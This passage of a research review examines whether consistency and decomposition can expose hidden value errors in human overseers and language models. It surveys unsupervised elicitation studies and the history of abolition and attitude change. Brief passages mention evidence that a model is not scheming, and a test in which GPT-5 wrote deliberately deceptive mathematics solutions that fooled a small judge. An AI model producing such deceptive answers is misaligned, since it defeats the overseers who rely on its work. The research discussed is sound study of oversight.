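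Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations, with less encouraging results. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Participants were most accurate when they hadn't consulted the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, because each knows things the other doesn't, but its advantage shrinks as models come to know nearly everything the person knows.

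The message counts are only suggestive, since people probably also send more messages about harder questions. The pattern didn't appear in a reading task, where participants had little knowledge of their own to use because they had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. The suggested strategy wouldn't help against a shared discount. If the overseer and the model both give the group a weight of 0.3, neither has information that could correct the other's weight.

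In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a form of decomposition. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received six smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For one translation, the list began with a request for the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the possible answers.

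The smaller questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many seem to have found support for part of the answer, or found nothing against it, and concluded that the whole answer was right.

The poor quality of the list may explain much of this. For the problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its smaller questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also stress that their result applies only to the simple methods they tested. Still, the result shows that people can check several true parts of an answer and miss the false one. An overseer's assistants could likewise confirm every count of people and every medical record, and become more confident in a ranking that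 depends on the figure of 0.3.

The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an automated attempt. A model split long answers into single claims, searched the web for evidence on each one, and used the results to decide whether the answer was right. This did no better than asking a model directly. Before searching, the system discarded any statement that looked like an opinion. Applied to the relief tree, it would have checked how many people each programme spares and discarded the weight.

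In an earlier experiment, some people caught the model's mistakes by questioning it until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues expect this to fail against a model whose beliefs are wrong but consistent, which is the same worry as the one about lock-in, but about facts.

### Putting the answers back together

Even if every part of a question gets a reasonable answer, combining the answers can lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten relied on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory had a 10% chance of being false, there would be a 10% chance that they were all wrong.

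Existing oversight methods don't handle this well. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a chain of deductions whose conclusion follows if each step holds, whereas these papers supply probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues mention that safety engineers map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another option is to rely on a few key papers, but then the conclusion depends on who selects them. The dependence can also be hard to find, because a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are correlated.

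Fifty relief rankings that all use the weight of 0.3 have the same problem. If the tree contains only one question about the weight, anyone can trace the rankings back to that answer and see that they will all fail if it is wrong. But if the tree contains the question "How much does this programme matter?" fifty times, the matching answers may look like fifty separate pieces of evidence. Assigning the questions to different AI models may not help much, since models tend to share errors.

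### Comparing the whole with the parts

Decomposition also allows a consistency check that the overseer's rankings alone can't provide. Suppose she ranks programme B above programme A by feel, but agrees that A would spare ten people and B four from the same harm. Her ranking then implies that her weight for the group is below 0.4. If she says 1 when the tester asks for the weight directly, her answers to the parts imply that A should come first, which contradicts her ranking. In the terms of a consistency check, P is "these questions make up that one" and Q is "the combined answer matches the direct answer".

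This could help someone who discounts the group without realising it. Her rankings might all agree with one another, and so might her stated principles, so the conflict between the two would show only when the tester compared them. She would still have to decide which answer to trust. Dai worried that splitting a task can lose knowledge that people can't put into words. A good translator, for instance, relies on a feel for whole sentences that she couldn't apply to one word at a time. Christiano accepted that amplification would lose some abilities like this, and proposed that it recover what it could from outside sources.

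Moral judgment may also depend on the whole case. An overseer may sincerely say that everyone counts equally but have a prejudice that shows only in her rankings, and then her answers about the parts are the better guide. Another may give some people a weight of 0.3 because she grew up with that view, yet be unable to bring herself to help four others and leave ten of those people to suffer. If her judgment were calculated from the parts, she would not face that choice or feel the reluctance that might have led her to doubt the weight.

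The overseer in the running example gives 0.3 both ways, so she passes this check too. But the tester now knows what to ask other people. A member of the group may not know how many people a well would serve or how long the illness lasts, but can still challenge the overseer's answer to the third question.

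## What coherence methods find in language models

Experiments on language models can test how well coherence alone recovers correct answers. The relief overseer example can't, because the overseer is imaginary and nobody can look up the right weight for the group. In these experiments, researchers use procedures that label statements true or false only by finding answers that are consistent with each other. They then grade the labels against answer keys that the procedures did not use.

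### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues tried a narrow version of cross-checking in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for truth in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. As Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researcher writes each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations for both. An algorithm then looks for a direction in those numbers that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A direction that tracked truth would do this, because a claim and its denial can't both be true.

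Many directions in a model's activations besides truth would also pass the consistency test. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can pick up whether a character in the prompt agrees with a claim. Someone who accepts a claim rejects its denial, so agreement obeys the same rule as truth. As in the formal argument for lock-in, a test for contradiction can't tell the two apart.

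### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a measure of mutual support. Their method, internal coherence maximization, uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The researchers give it a list of unlabelled claims and search for the set of true-or-false labels, D, with the highest score

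U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. P(D) is mutual predictability. The researchers hide one claim's label, show the model all the other labelled claims, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for each claim and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high when each label is easy to guess from the others. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

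There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, compare the consistent ways of labelling that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
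4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Four sets of labels avoid contradiction. Two are mixed, such as the set that favours both honesty and cheating, so one label is a poor guide to the other. The other two each follow a simple rule, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. The honest set scores higher because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability, which it learned to do from text people wrote.

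### What the method recovered

Wen and colleagues trained some models on labels their method produced and others on correct labels or labels from crowdworkers. The table compares the accuracy of these models and of contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Trained on correct or crowd labels | Trained on labels from internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
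| Separating true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (crowd labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | Not reported |

The method did almost as well as training on correct labels for mathematics and misconceptions, and better than training on single crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness. However, the answer key for helpfulness was the majority view of four people, so the method was better at predicting a small panel's opinion. If the panel had shared a value error, the method would have scored higher by reproducing it.

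Most of the success came from mutual predictability. Removing the penalty for contradictions did only moderate harm on the misconceptions task, but the penalty was essential for judging helpfulness. Without it, the search tended to give every claim the same label, which makes labels easy to predict but useless.

Starting judgments also mattered less than in Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, because the search could later correct them. This suggests that a bad start need not lead to a bad equilibrium, but the search could recover only because the pretrained model could already distinguish true answers from false ones fairly well.

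Five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test posts, where guessing would get 50%. A consistency check would have found nothing to correct. The method did much better because the model had picked up patterns in writing that the annotators missed. We know it did better only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

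Wen and colleagues also designed a task the method should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and in each pair of poems they counted the one that mentioned the sun as "better". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance because nothing in how it judged poems favored the sun.

The same would probably happen to the relief overseer's discount if nobody else shared it. If a developer replaced her rankings with labels from this method, the labels would reflect the view of relief most natural to the model, and her discount would be lost. But the method would also remove a correct value that few people had written about.

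### Moral judgments and equal rights

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral questions. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments about everyday conduct, it reached at least 81% accuracy with all four models they tested. On ETHICS, the question set that Kim and Flanigan also used, it raised one small model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

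"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who labelled the questions. ETHICS also excludes items on which its annotators disagreed too much, so it leaves out many of the cases where people's values conflict. The results are good evidence that pretrained models encode what most annotators think about everyday morality, but they can't show whether the annotators were right.

A third test is closer to the relief case. It combines 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. A model fails on a statement if it does not affirm the right. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of statements on average and chat models on 9.9%. With internal coherence maximization, the failure rate fell to 4.1%.

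Coherence may have removed the discounts here, because if a model affirms a right for 200 groups, denying it to the next one makes the labels harder to predict. But a procedure that labelled every statement true would get a perfect score on this test, and Wen and colleagues found that maximising predictability can push labels towards that outcome. Some failures may not be due to prejudice, since a model might deny that a group *has* a right because many countries withhold it. All the models failed less often when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

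Improvements were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that the training text contains sustained arguments for treating these groups differently, which would make the exceptions easier to predict.

### Why coherence can find the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

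χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to each answer once it has seen the earlier ones. This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code built from the model's expectations. The most coherent answers are therefore the ones that are simplest to describe for someone who already expects what the model expects.

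Internal coherence maximization uses a closely related score, based on predicting each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues also argue that a simplified form of debate, in which two sides keep revising their arguments in reply to each other, optimises coherence exactly.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem says that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the best guaranteed accuracy in bad cases comes from starting with expectations as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation of that process. They acknowledge that this proves little, because the theorem maximises a lower bound that may be far below the accuracy people actually get, and they have not compared their approach with rival methods in experiments.

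In one preliminary test, GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems. A very small model rated the deceptive solutions as more plausible when it judged them one at a time. When it considered solutions to several related problems together, the honest ones were more consistent with one another. A false step in mathematics tends to contradict something true elsewhere, but a discount that someone applies throughout their value judgments need not contradict anything.

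### When the training text is wrong about a value

Suppose a model learns about relief from newspapers whose writers answer three questions: who should be first to get medicine, who should be first to get clean water, and who should be first to get shelter. In each of two towns, 55% of writers discount the disfavoured group on each question. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurs, and how many bits it takes to describe if the model has learned these frequencies exactly.

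| Writers' answers | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Count the group equally on all three questions | 25% (2.00 bits) | 45% (1.15 bits) |
| Discount the group on exactly two questions | 20% for each of the three pairs (2.32 bits) | None |
| Discount the group on all three questions | 15% (2.74 bits) | 55% (0.86 bits) |

A model that answered each question separately by following the majority would discount the group every time in both towns. In the first town, maximising coherence instead selects equal treatment, because it is the simplest complete set of answers. The writers there who count everyone equally all give the same three answers, while most of those who discount the group make a haphazard exception on one of the three questions.

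In the second town, the discounters are as consistent as their opponents and there are more of them, so the most coherent answers include the discount. But Wen and colleagues' version of the score would not separate the two sides, because on either side any two answers predict the third with certainty. The result could then depend on the random starting labels.

So coherence can correct a value that most of the training text gets wrong, provided the error is inconsistent and the better view is consistent. This is probably the strongest case for coherence that the theory supports, but it also means that a prejudice is harder to remove when it is consistent.

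Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory or some other coherent falsehood. They answer that most such falsehoods are incoherent with what the pretrained model has learned. But they accept that the correct answers must be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model's expectations. If equal weights are right, the first town meets this condition but the second doesn't, because the equal answers in the second take 1.15 bits and an average set takes 0.99. When the condition fails, they say, the method may converge on something coherent but false.

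They also suggest that history supports their view, because "new, *incoming observations*" have almost always undone mistaken ideologies such as the defence of slavery. Their example of such an observation is the idea of universal human rights, but that is another value, not an empirical finding. If a model had been trained before the idea spread, its training text might have contained little that contradicted the defence of slavery.

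Coherence can also pull answers towards a style that nobody wanted. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrite its answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, each time in light of its other answers. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the emotional ones, until the model was describing photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The emotional answers barely changed, so the larger group of judgments doesn't always pull the smaller group towards it. The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

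### Finding the wrong thing

In Wen and colleagues' tests, the most obvious way to divide the claims was usually by truth or helpfulness. Canavan and colleagues tried tasks where another distinction was more obvious. Because internal coherence maximization takes a lot of compute, they used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute that takes less. In this method, a model labels examples, reads its own labels, and labels the examples again. They also tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods.

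One task used political comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the prompt was about whether a comment was left-wing, the methods mostly sorted the comments by political leaning, as they should. When it was about whether the comment was factually correct, nearly all the methods still sorted by political leaning. Those labels would have fitted together well even though they did not measure factual correctness.

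The methods seem to lose more accuracy when the distraction is more noticeable. When the researchers added a line to mathematics problems saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually cost less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually cost less than 2. Training on easier problems with known answers, or combining many methods, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

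A developer might use such a method on relief programmes, hoping to recover a judgment of how much suffering each one prevents. The search could instead settle on whether a programme sounds like something the left or the right would support. The labels would still be predictable and free of contradictions, so without an answer key she might not notice the mistake, a kind of failure that Canavan and colleagues call silent.

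### Political claims mixed with mathematics

The same team also tested whether the methods could identify questions without a definite answer. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative statements, rewritten to contain only claims about what ought to be done. One statement was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect solutions a low score, and political statements a score in between.

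To measure this, they calculated

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political scores, Var for how widely a set of scores spreads, and μ for its average. The result is close to 1 if the political scores bunch together near the average mathematics score. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same average and spread equally, as they would if the method were just as sure about gun rights as about arithmetic.

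Every method that lacked labels for the task scored below 0.6. Some ranked correct mathematical solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. A low score doesn't always mean overconfidence, because contrast-consistent search partly sorted the statements by whether they were about mathematics or politics, which also lowers the score. But bootstrapped prompting, the method most like internal coherence maximization, did well on mathematics and was overconfident about politics.

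The researchers assumed that political claims like these have no objectively correct answer. A moral realist would disagree but should still worry about the methods, because their confidence would be no better justified if she were right. Such a system could answer firmly when asked whether the group's suffering counts for less, and give no sign that it is less reliable on that question than on arithmetic.

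### How coherent models' own values are

While these methods search for coherent answers, other research tests whether the preferences that models already express are coherent. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many forced choices between pairs of outcomes and concluded that larger and more capable models have more coherent preferences. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the 2025 tests included whether preferences were transitive and whether models traded one good for another at a steady rate. A model that always traded ten members of one group for three other people would do well on the second test, although most people would reject its values.

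Ajayi and colleagues doubted that the models were so coherent. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated outcome, it should also prefer any better version to that outcome, so its rate of choosing a version over the unrelated outcomes should never fall as the versions improve.

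On average across 16 model set-ups, the rate stayed level or rose throughout in only 59.5% of cases. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a model without assistant training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2%. When asked to compare two versions directly, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time.

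The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves did rise overall. Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom. They think the training text contains real moral disagreement on these topics. That would fit the theory of Qiu and colleagues, but the finding is based on one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

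The relief overseer would get a perfect score. Suppose the seven versions are programmes that spare 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 members of the group, and she compares each with Programme B, which spares four other people. If she gives each member of the group a weight of 0.3, she prefers B to the first four programmes but not to the fifth or later ones, because 14 × 0.3 is 4.2. An impartial overseer switches at the second programme, which spares five people instead of four. Both overseers pass because neither switches back to B.

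In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions within a single moral outlook. They wrote four dilemmas, such as whether to tell a dying woman with dementia that her husband is dead. They asked three small open models about each dilemma in three ways meant to suggest the same school of ethics, then translated the answers into formal logic. Across all four dilemmas, an average of 25% of answer pairs conflicted under prompts about duty and 22% under utilitarian prompts. In the dementia case, the average under prompts about duty was 78%.

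These figures probably overstate the problem. In one of the paper's examples, one prompt asks whether lying to the woman is morally correct, and another asks whether telling her the truth is. Both of the model's answers included a compassionate case for the lie. Nokhiz and colleagues counted them as conflicting because the choice depended on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. These views differ in emphasis, and a person could easily hold both. Each model's figure for a dilemma also comes from only three pairs of answers.

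Even so, the ladder experiment makes it hard to believe that the models it tested had fully coherent values. A tester therefore has plenty of conflicts to find, as with the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied. But developers are looking for ways to make models more coherent, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training reward. They treat coherent values and reasonable values as separate requirements for trusting a system. Training for coherence alone could make a model weigh every group consistently without making any of those weights right.

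## How past moral reforms came about

The history of moral reform covers whole societies over a century or more, while experiments on moral judgment usually follow people for minutes or months. This history can help show whether people find errors in their values by internal critique, in which they give up a practice because it conflicts with principles they already hold. Britain's abolition of slavery is the best-known case. Its campaigners argued this way, but historians disagree about how much their arguments achieved.

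### A century of Quaker argument

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. They cited the golden rule and pointed out that it makes no exception for descent or colour. The protest went from one Quaker meeting to the next, and none of them would rule on it. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776.

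Few communities have been better suited to correcting themselves than the Quakers. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that they had no fixed theology, gave dissenters more room than other churches did, and were hostile to violence, without which slavery could not operate. Yet Quaker critics of slavery needed more than argument. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, ran a sword through a hollowed-out book at a Quaker gathering and splashed those nearby with red juice from a bladder hidden inside. The Quakers disowned him. Brown thinks later critics succeeded partly because giving up slaves had become a way to show who was a true Quaker.

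### Petitions, boycotts and revolts

In 1785 Thomas Clarkson won a Latin essay prize at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He had entered for the honour, but what he learned disturbed him so much that he gave up a career in the church to campaign. Two years later he and eleven others, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They attacked the trade instead of slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline once ships stopped bringing new captives.

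Clarkson collected evidence from sailors and ships' records. The society circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Olaudah Equiano, who had spent years in slavery, published his life story in 1789. Manchester's petition had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the city's population, according to Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery*. Campaigners had sent Parliament 183 petitions by the end of 1788, according to New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007). Planters, merchants and shipowners also sent petitions. Parliament compromised that year with the Dolben Act, which limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size.

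The House of Commons rejected a motion to abolish the slave trade in 1791 by 163 votes to 88. Around 300,000 people then gave up sugar grown by slaves, and in 1792 about 400,000 signed petitions. *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) describes this campaign. On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, called for immediate abolition. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually". The Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85, and the trade went on for another 15 years. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls Dundas a "great delayer" of abolition.

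Enslaved people had meanwhile begun to free themselves. In August 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and when Napoleon tried to restore it, the former slaves defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804. The revolt may have set back the campaign in Britain. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* explains that people came to associate abolition with revolution and hostility to the monarchy, which must have worried those in power.

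Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, but slavery did not die out as campaigners had hoped. In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. News of the reprisals strengthened the campaign in Britain. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that 20% of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833. The abolition act passed that year freed about 800,000 people, starting in 1834. The government paid their owners £20 million but paid the freed people nothing, and most of them had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

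### Why Britain, and why then

The campaigners could appeal to values people already held. Michele Moody-Adams, who questioned Brandt's reading of the Hopi, thinks people make moral progress by better understanding concepts they already have, such as justice. She thinks they often fail to progress because they choose not to know what they could easily find out. Brown likewise says the campaign made visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". In the 1770s British and American politicians were already blaming each other for slavery, which they would hardly have done if they had seen nothing wrong with it.

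But the golden rule was as familiar in 1688 as in 1787, so it can't explain why a mass movement began when it did. Brown attributes the timing to the American Revolution. Slavery had benefited almost everyone in the empire except the enslaved, and few people with influence had a reason to raise the subject until the quarrel with the colonies gave them one. Defeat then left many Britons looking for proof that their country was still virtuous.

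In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah offers a related explanation, that people gave up duelling, foot-binding and slavery when these practices began to bring dishonour. They had heard good arguments against all three long before. British workers' own honour was also at stake, since slavery made manual labour seem degrading. Honour may well explain why people acted on a value they already held. But it had also sustained duelling, so it can protect bad values as well as good ones.

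Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abandoned slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free trade more attractive. If he was right, moral arguments played little part in abolition. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, reports that research from that decade disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, though his point about free-market ideas lasted longer.

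Figueroa and Fouka tested these explanations against about 12,000 petitions and MPs' votes in 1833. Petitions came disproportionately from industrialising places. In Parliament, opinions on free trade did not explain votes for abolition, which counts against the remaining part of Williams's argument. Economic interests still mattered, as the table shows.

| Members of Parliament | Share linked to slave ownership | Position on abolition | Moral language in speeches |
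|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Only one member | In favour | More about harm and fairness |
| Merchants | 30% | Fairly neutral | No clear leaning |
| Gentry | 15% | Fairly neutral | No clear leaning |
| Nobility | 7% | Less supportive, but not significantly | Less about harm and fairness |

If income had been the only influence, merchants should have opposed abolition more than nobles did. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that values and interests both mattered and that change came when industry gave power to people who disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it. Their measure of values is rough because it counts words from a list compiled for modern English. Manufacturers may also have found it easier to talk about fairness because they owned no plantations.

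Elizabeth Anderson gives enslaved people a larger role in abolition. She argues that power over others biases people's moral judgment, so the powerful seldom correct themselves by reflection and others have to confront them through petitions, boycotts or revolt. One of her examples is John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists seriously challenged it. He published his attack on it in 1788, 34 years after his last voyage. The effect of revolts is harder to judge, since the revolt in Saint-Domingue may have delayed British abolition and the one in Jamaica probably hastened it.

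Anderson also thinks a movement can vindicate its moral claims by trying out the alternative. Planters had predicted that freed slaves would turn violent and refuse to work. They did not turn violent, but Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half over the next decade, partly because many freed people preferred to farm for themselves. A planter could call that outcome a failure. We can call it a success only if we count what the freed people wanted, and much of the dispute between the two sides had been about whether to count it.

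### The defenders of slavery

Critics spent decades telling slaveholders that their values conflicted, so slaveholders' replies are a good test of lock-in. Some already accepted the conflict that a consistency check would have revealed, and did nothing about it. In 1773 Patrick Henry, the Virginian who later demanded liberty or death, wrote to a Quaker that he kept slaves because living without them was inconvenient, adding, "I will not, I cannot justify it."

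Many defences relied on claims that evidence could test.

| Claim | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Traders bought captives from just wars who would otherwise have been killed | Traders also bought kidnapped people, and their demand encouraged raids. By the later eighteenth century many people treated the claim as a convenient fiction. |
| The slave trade trained sailors for the navy | Clarkson's records showed that it killed sailors at a much higher rate than other trades. |
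| Slaves who ran away had a mental illness | Samuel Cartwright, the doctor who named the illness in 1851, had little evidence for it except that they ran away. |
| Freedom drove Black Americans insane | The claim came from errors in the 1840 census. |

The census had listed one Black person in 162 as insane or an "idiot" in the free states, compared with one in 1,558 in the slave states. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor, found that some towns had reported insane Black residents when they had no Black residents. In Worcester, the 133 people listed as Black and insane were white patients at the state asylum. John C. Calhoun, then secretary of state, had used the figures to defend slavery. He reportedly answered that there were so many errors that they balanced out. Correcting the census did not address his other reasons for supporting slavery.

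Some defences did not depend on mistakes of this kind. Southern clergymen correctly pointed out that the Bible regulates slavery without forbidding it, so their opponents had to argue about what the Bible's authority required.

Abraham Lincoln made a consistency argument against slavery in a private note from the 1850s. He reasoned that if a man may enslave another because his own skin is lighter, then he must be a slave to the first man he meets whose skin is lighter still. He applied the same reasoning to intelligence. The argument should trouble anyone who thinks slavery suits other people but not himself.

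George Fitzhugh answered this objection in *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857). He refused to rest the case on race alone and argued that slavery was right in principle for white workers too. He called free labourers "slaves without masters" because, he said, an employer could dismiss them when they were old or ill, whereas an owner had to go on feeding his slaves. He denied that people are born with equal rights and thought that most would be better off with a master. The relief overseer could answer the charge of bias in the same way, by discounting her own neighbours as well.

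Parts of Fitzhugh's case could be challenged on the facts. He was right that many factory workers were hungry, but he described plantations as far kinder than they were. Still, comparing diets could not settle whether being free matters for its own sake. His reply shows that lock-in can happen outside thought experiments, and that someone can remove an inconsistency by extending the bad value.

Few southerners followed him all the way. Politicians didn't want to tell white voters that they might be fit for slavery, so most kept their belief in equality and made an exception for Black people. But the South moved in his direction. Leading slaveholders of the revolutionary period had often called slavery an evil they didn't know how to end, but by 1837 Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". Criticism seems to have pushed many slaveholders to resolve the conflict by giving up their doubts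 about slavery, and it took the Civil War to free the people they owned.

### Changing attitudes to same-sex relationships

Surveys tracked the change in American attitudes to same-sex relationships as it happened, which makes its causes easier to study. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 attitudes in a long-running national survey and found that support for same-sex marriage had changed the most, rising from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. In *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, Downey estimates that people changing their minds contributed about twice as much to the shift in attitudes since 1987 as younger generations replacing older ones.

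Correcting a factual error does not seem to have been enough to change public opinion. American psychiatrists voted to remove homosexuality from their list of mental disorders in 1973, but public disapproval rose over the next 18 years. In 1991, 77% of Americans said that sex between two people of the same sex was always wrong. By 1993 the figure had fallen to 66%. Rosenfeld points to two likely causes of the fall. Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign gave gay rights their most powerful ally so far, and a growing number of gay people came out to friends and relatives.

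Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, interviewed the same 1,378 people in 2008, 2014 and 2016. When someone went from knowing of no gay friends or relatives to knowing of at least one, the probability that they supported full marriage rights rose by over 20 percentage points. Gay people may also come out to friends who are already becoming more tolerant, but the effect remained when Lee and Mutz allowed for this. Contact, declining religiosity and education together accounted for about 30% of the overall rise in support.

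A woman who learns that her brother is gay may discover that some of her beliefs about gay people were false. She may also find that she both loves him and condemns how he lives, a conflict his secrecy had hidden from her. That would be a kind of internal critique, but she could not have carried it out alone, because she needed him to tell her. Some families in this position rejected their gay relative.

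### On the doorstep and in the classroom

Experiments can separate argument from personal contact better than history can. In Miami, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to talk to voters for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to connect it to what transgender people go through. A comparison group talked about recycling. Among the 501 people who came to the door, those who talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did, and the effect lasted at least three months. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

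The exercise looks like a consistency check, since it invites voters who object to how they were treated to apply the same objection to how someone else is treated. But later experiments with 6,869 voters suggest that this comparison wasn't essential. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) found that arguments alone had no detectable effect on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that also included personal stories, exchanged without judgment, reduced hostility for at least four months, though only by 0.08 standard deviations. A similar approach also improved attitudes towards transgender people, even when canvassers only showed a video of someone else's story.

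Argument had more effect in a philosophy class. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students into two groups. One group read an article arguing that the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other studied charitable giving. The researchers then checked campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students whose purchases they could trace.

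| | Studied meat ethics | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Larger purchases containing meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Larger purchases containing meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

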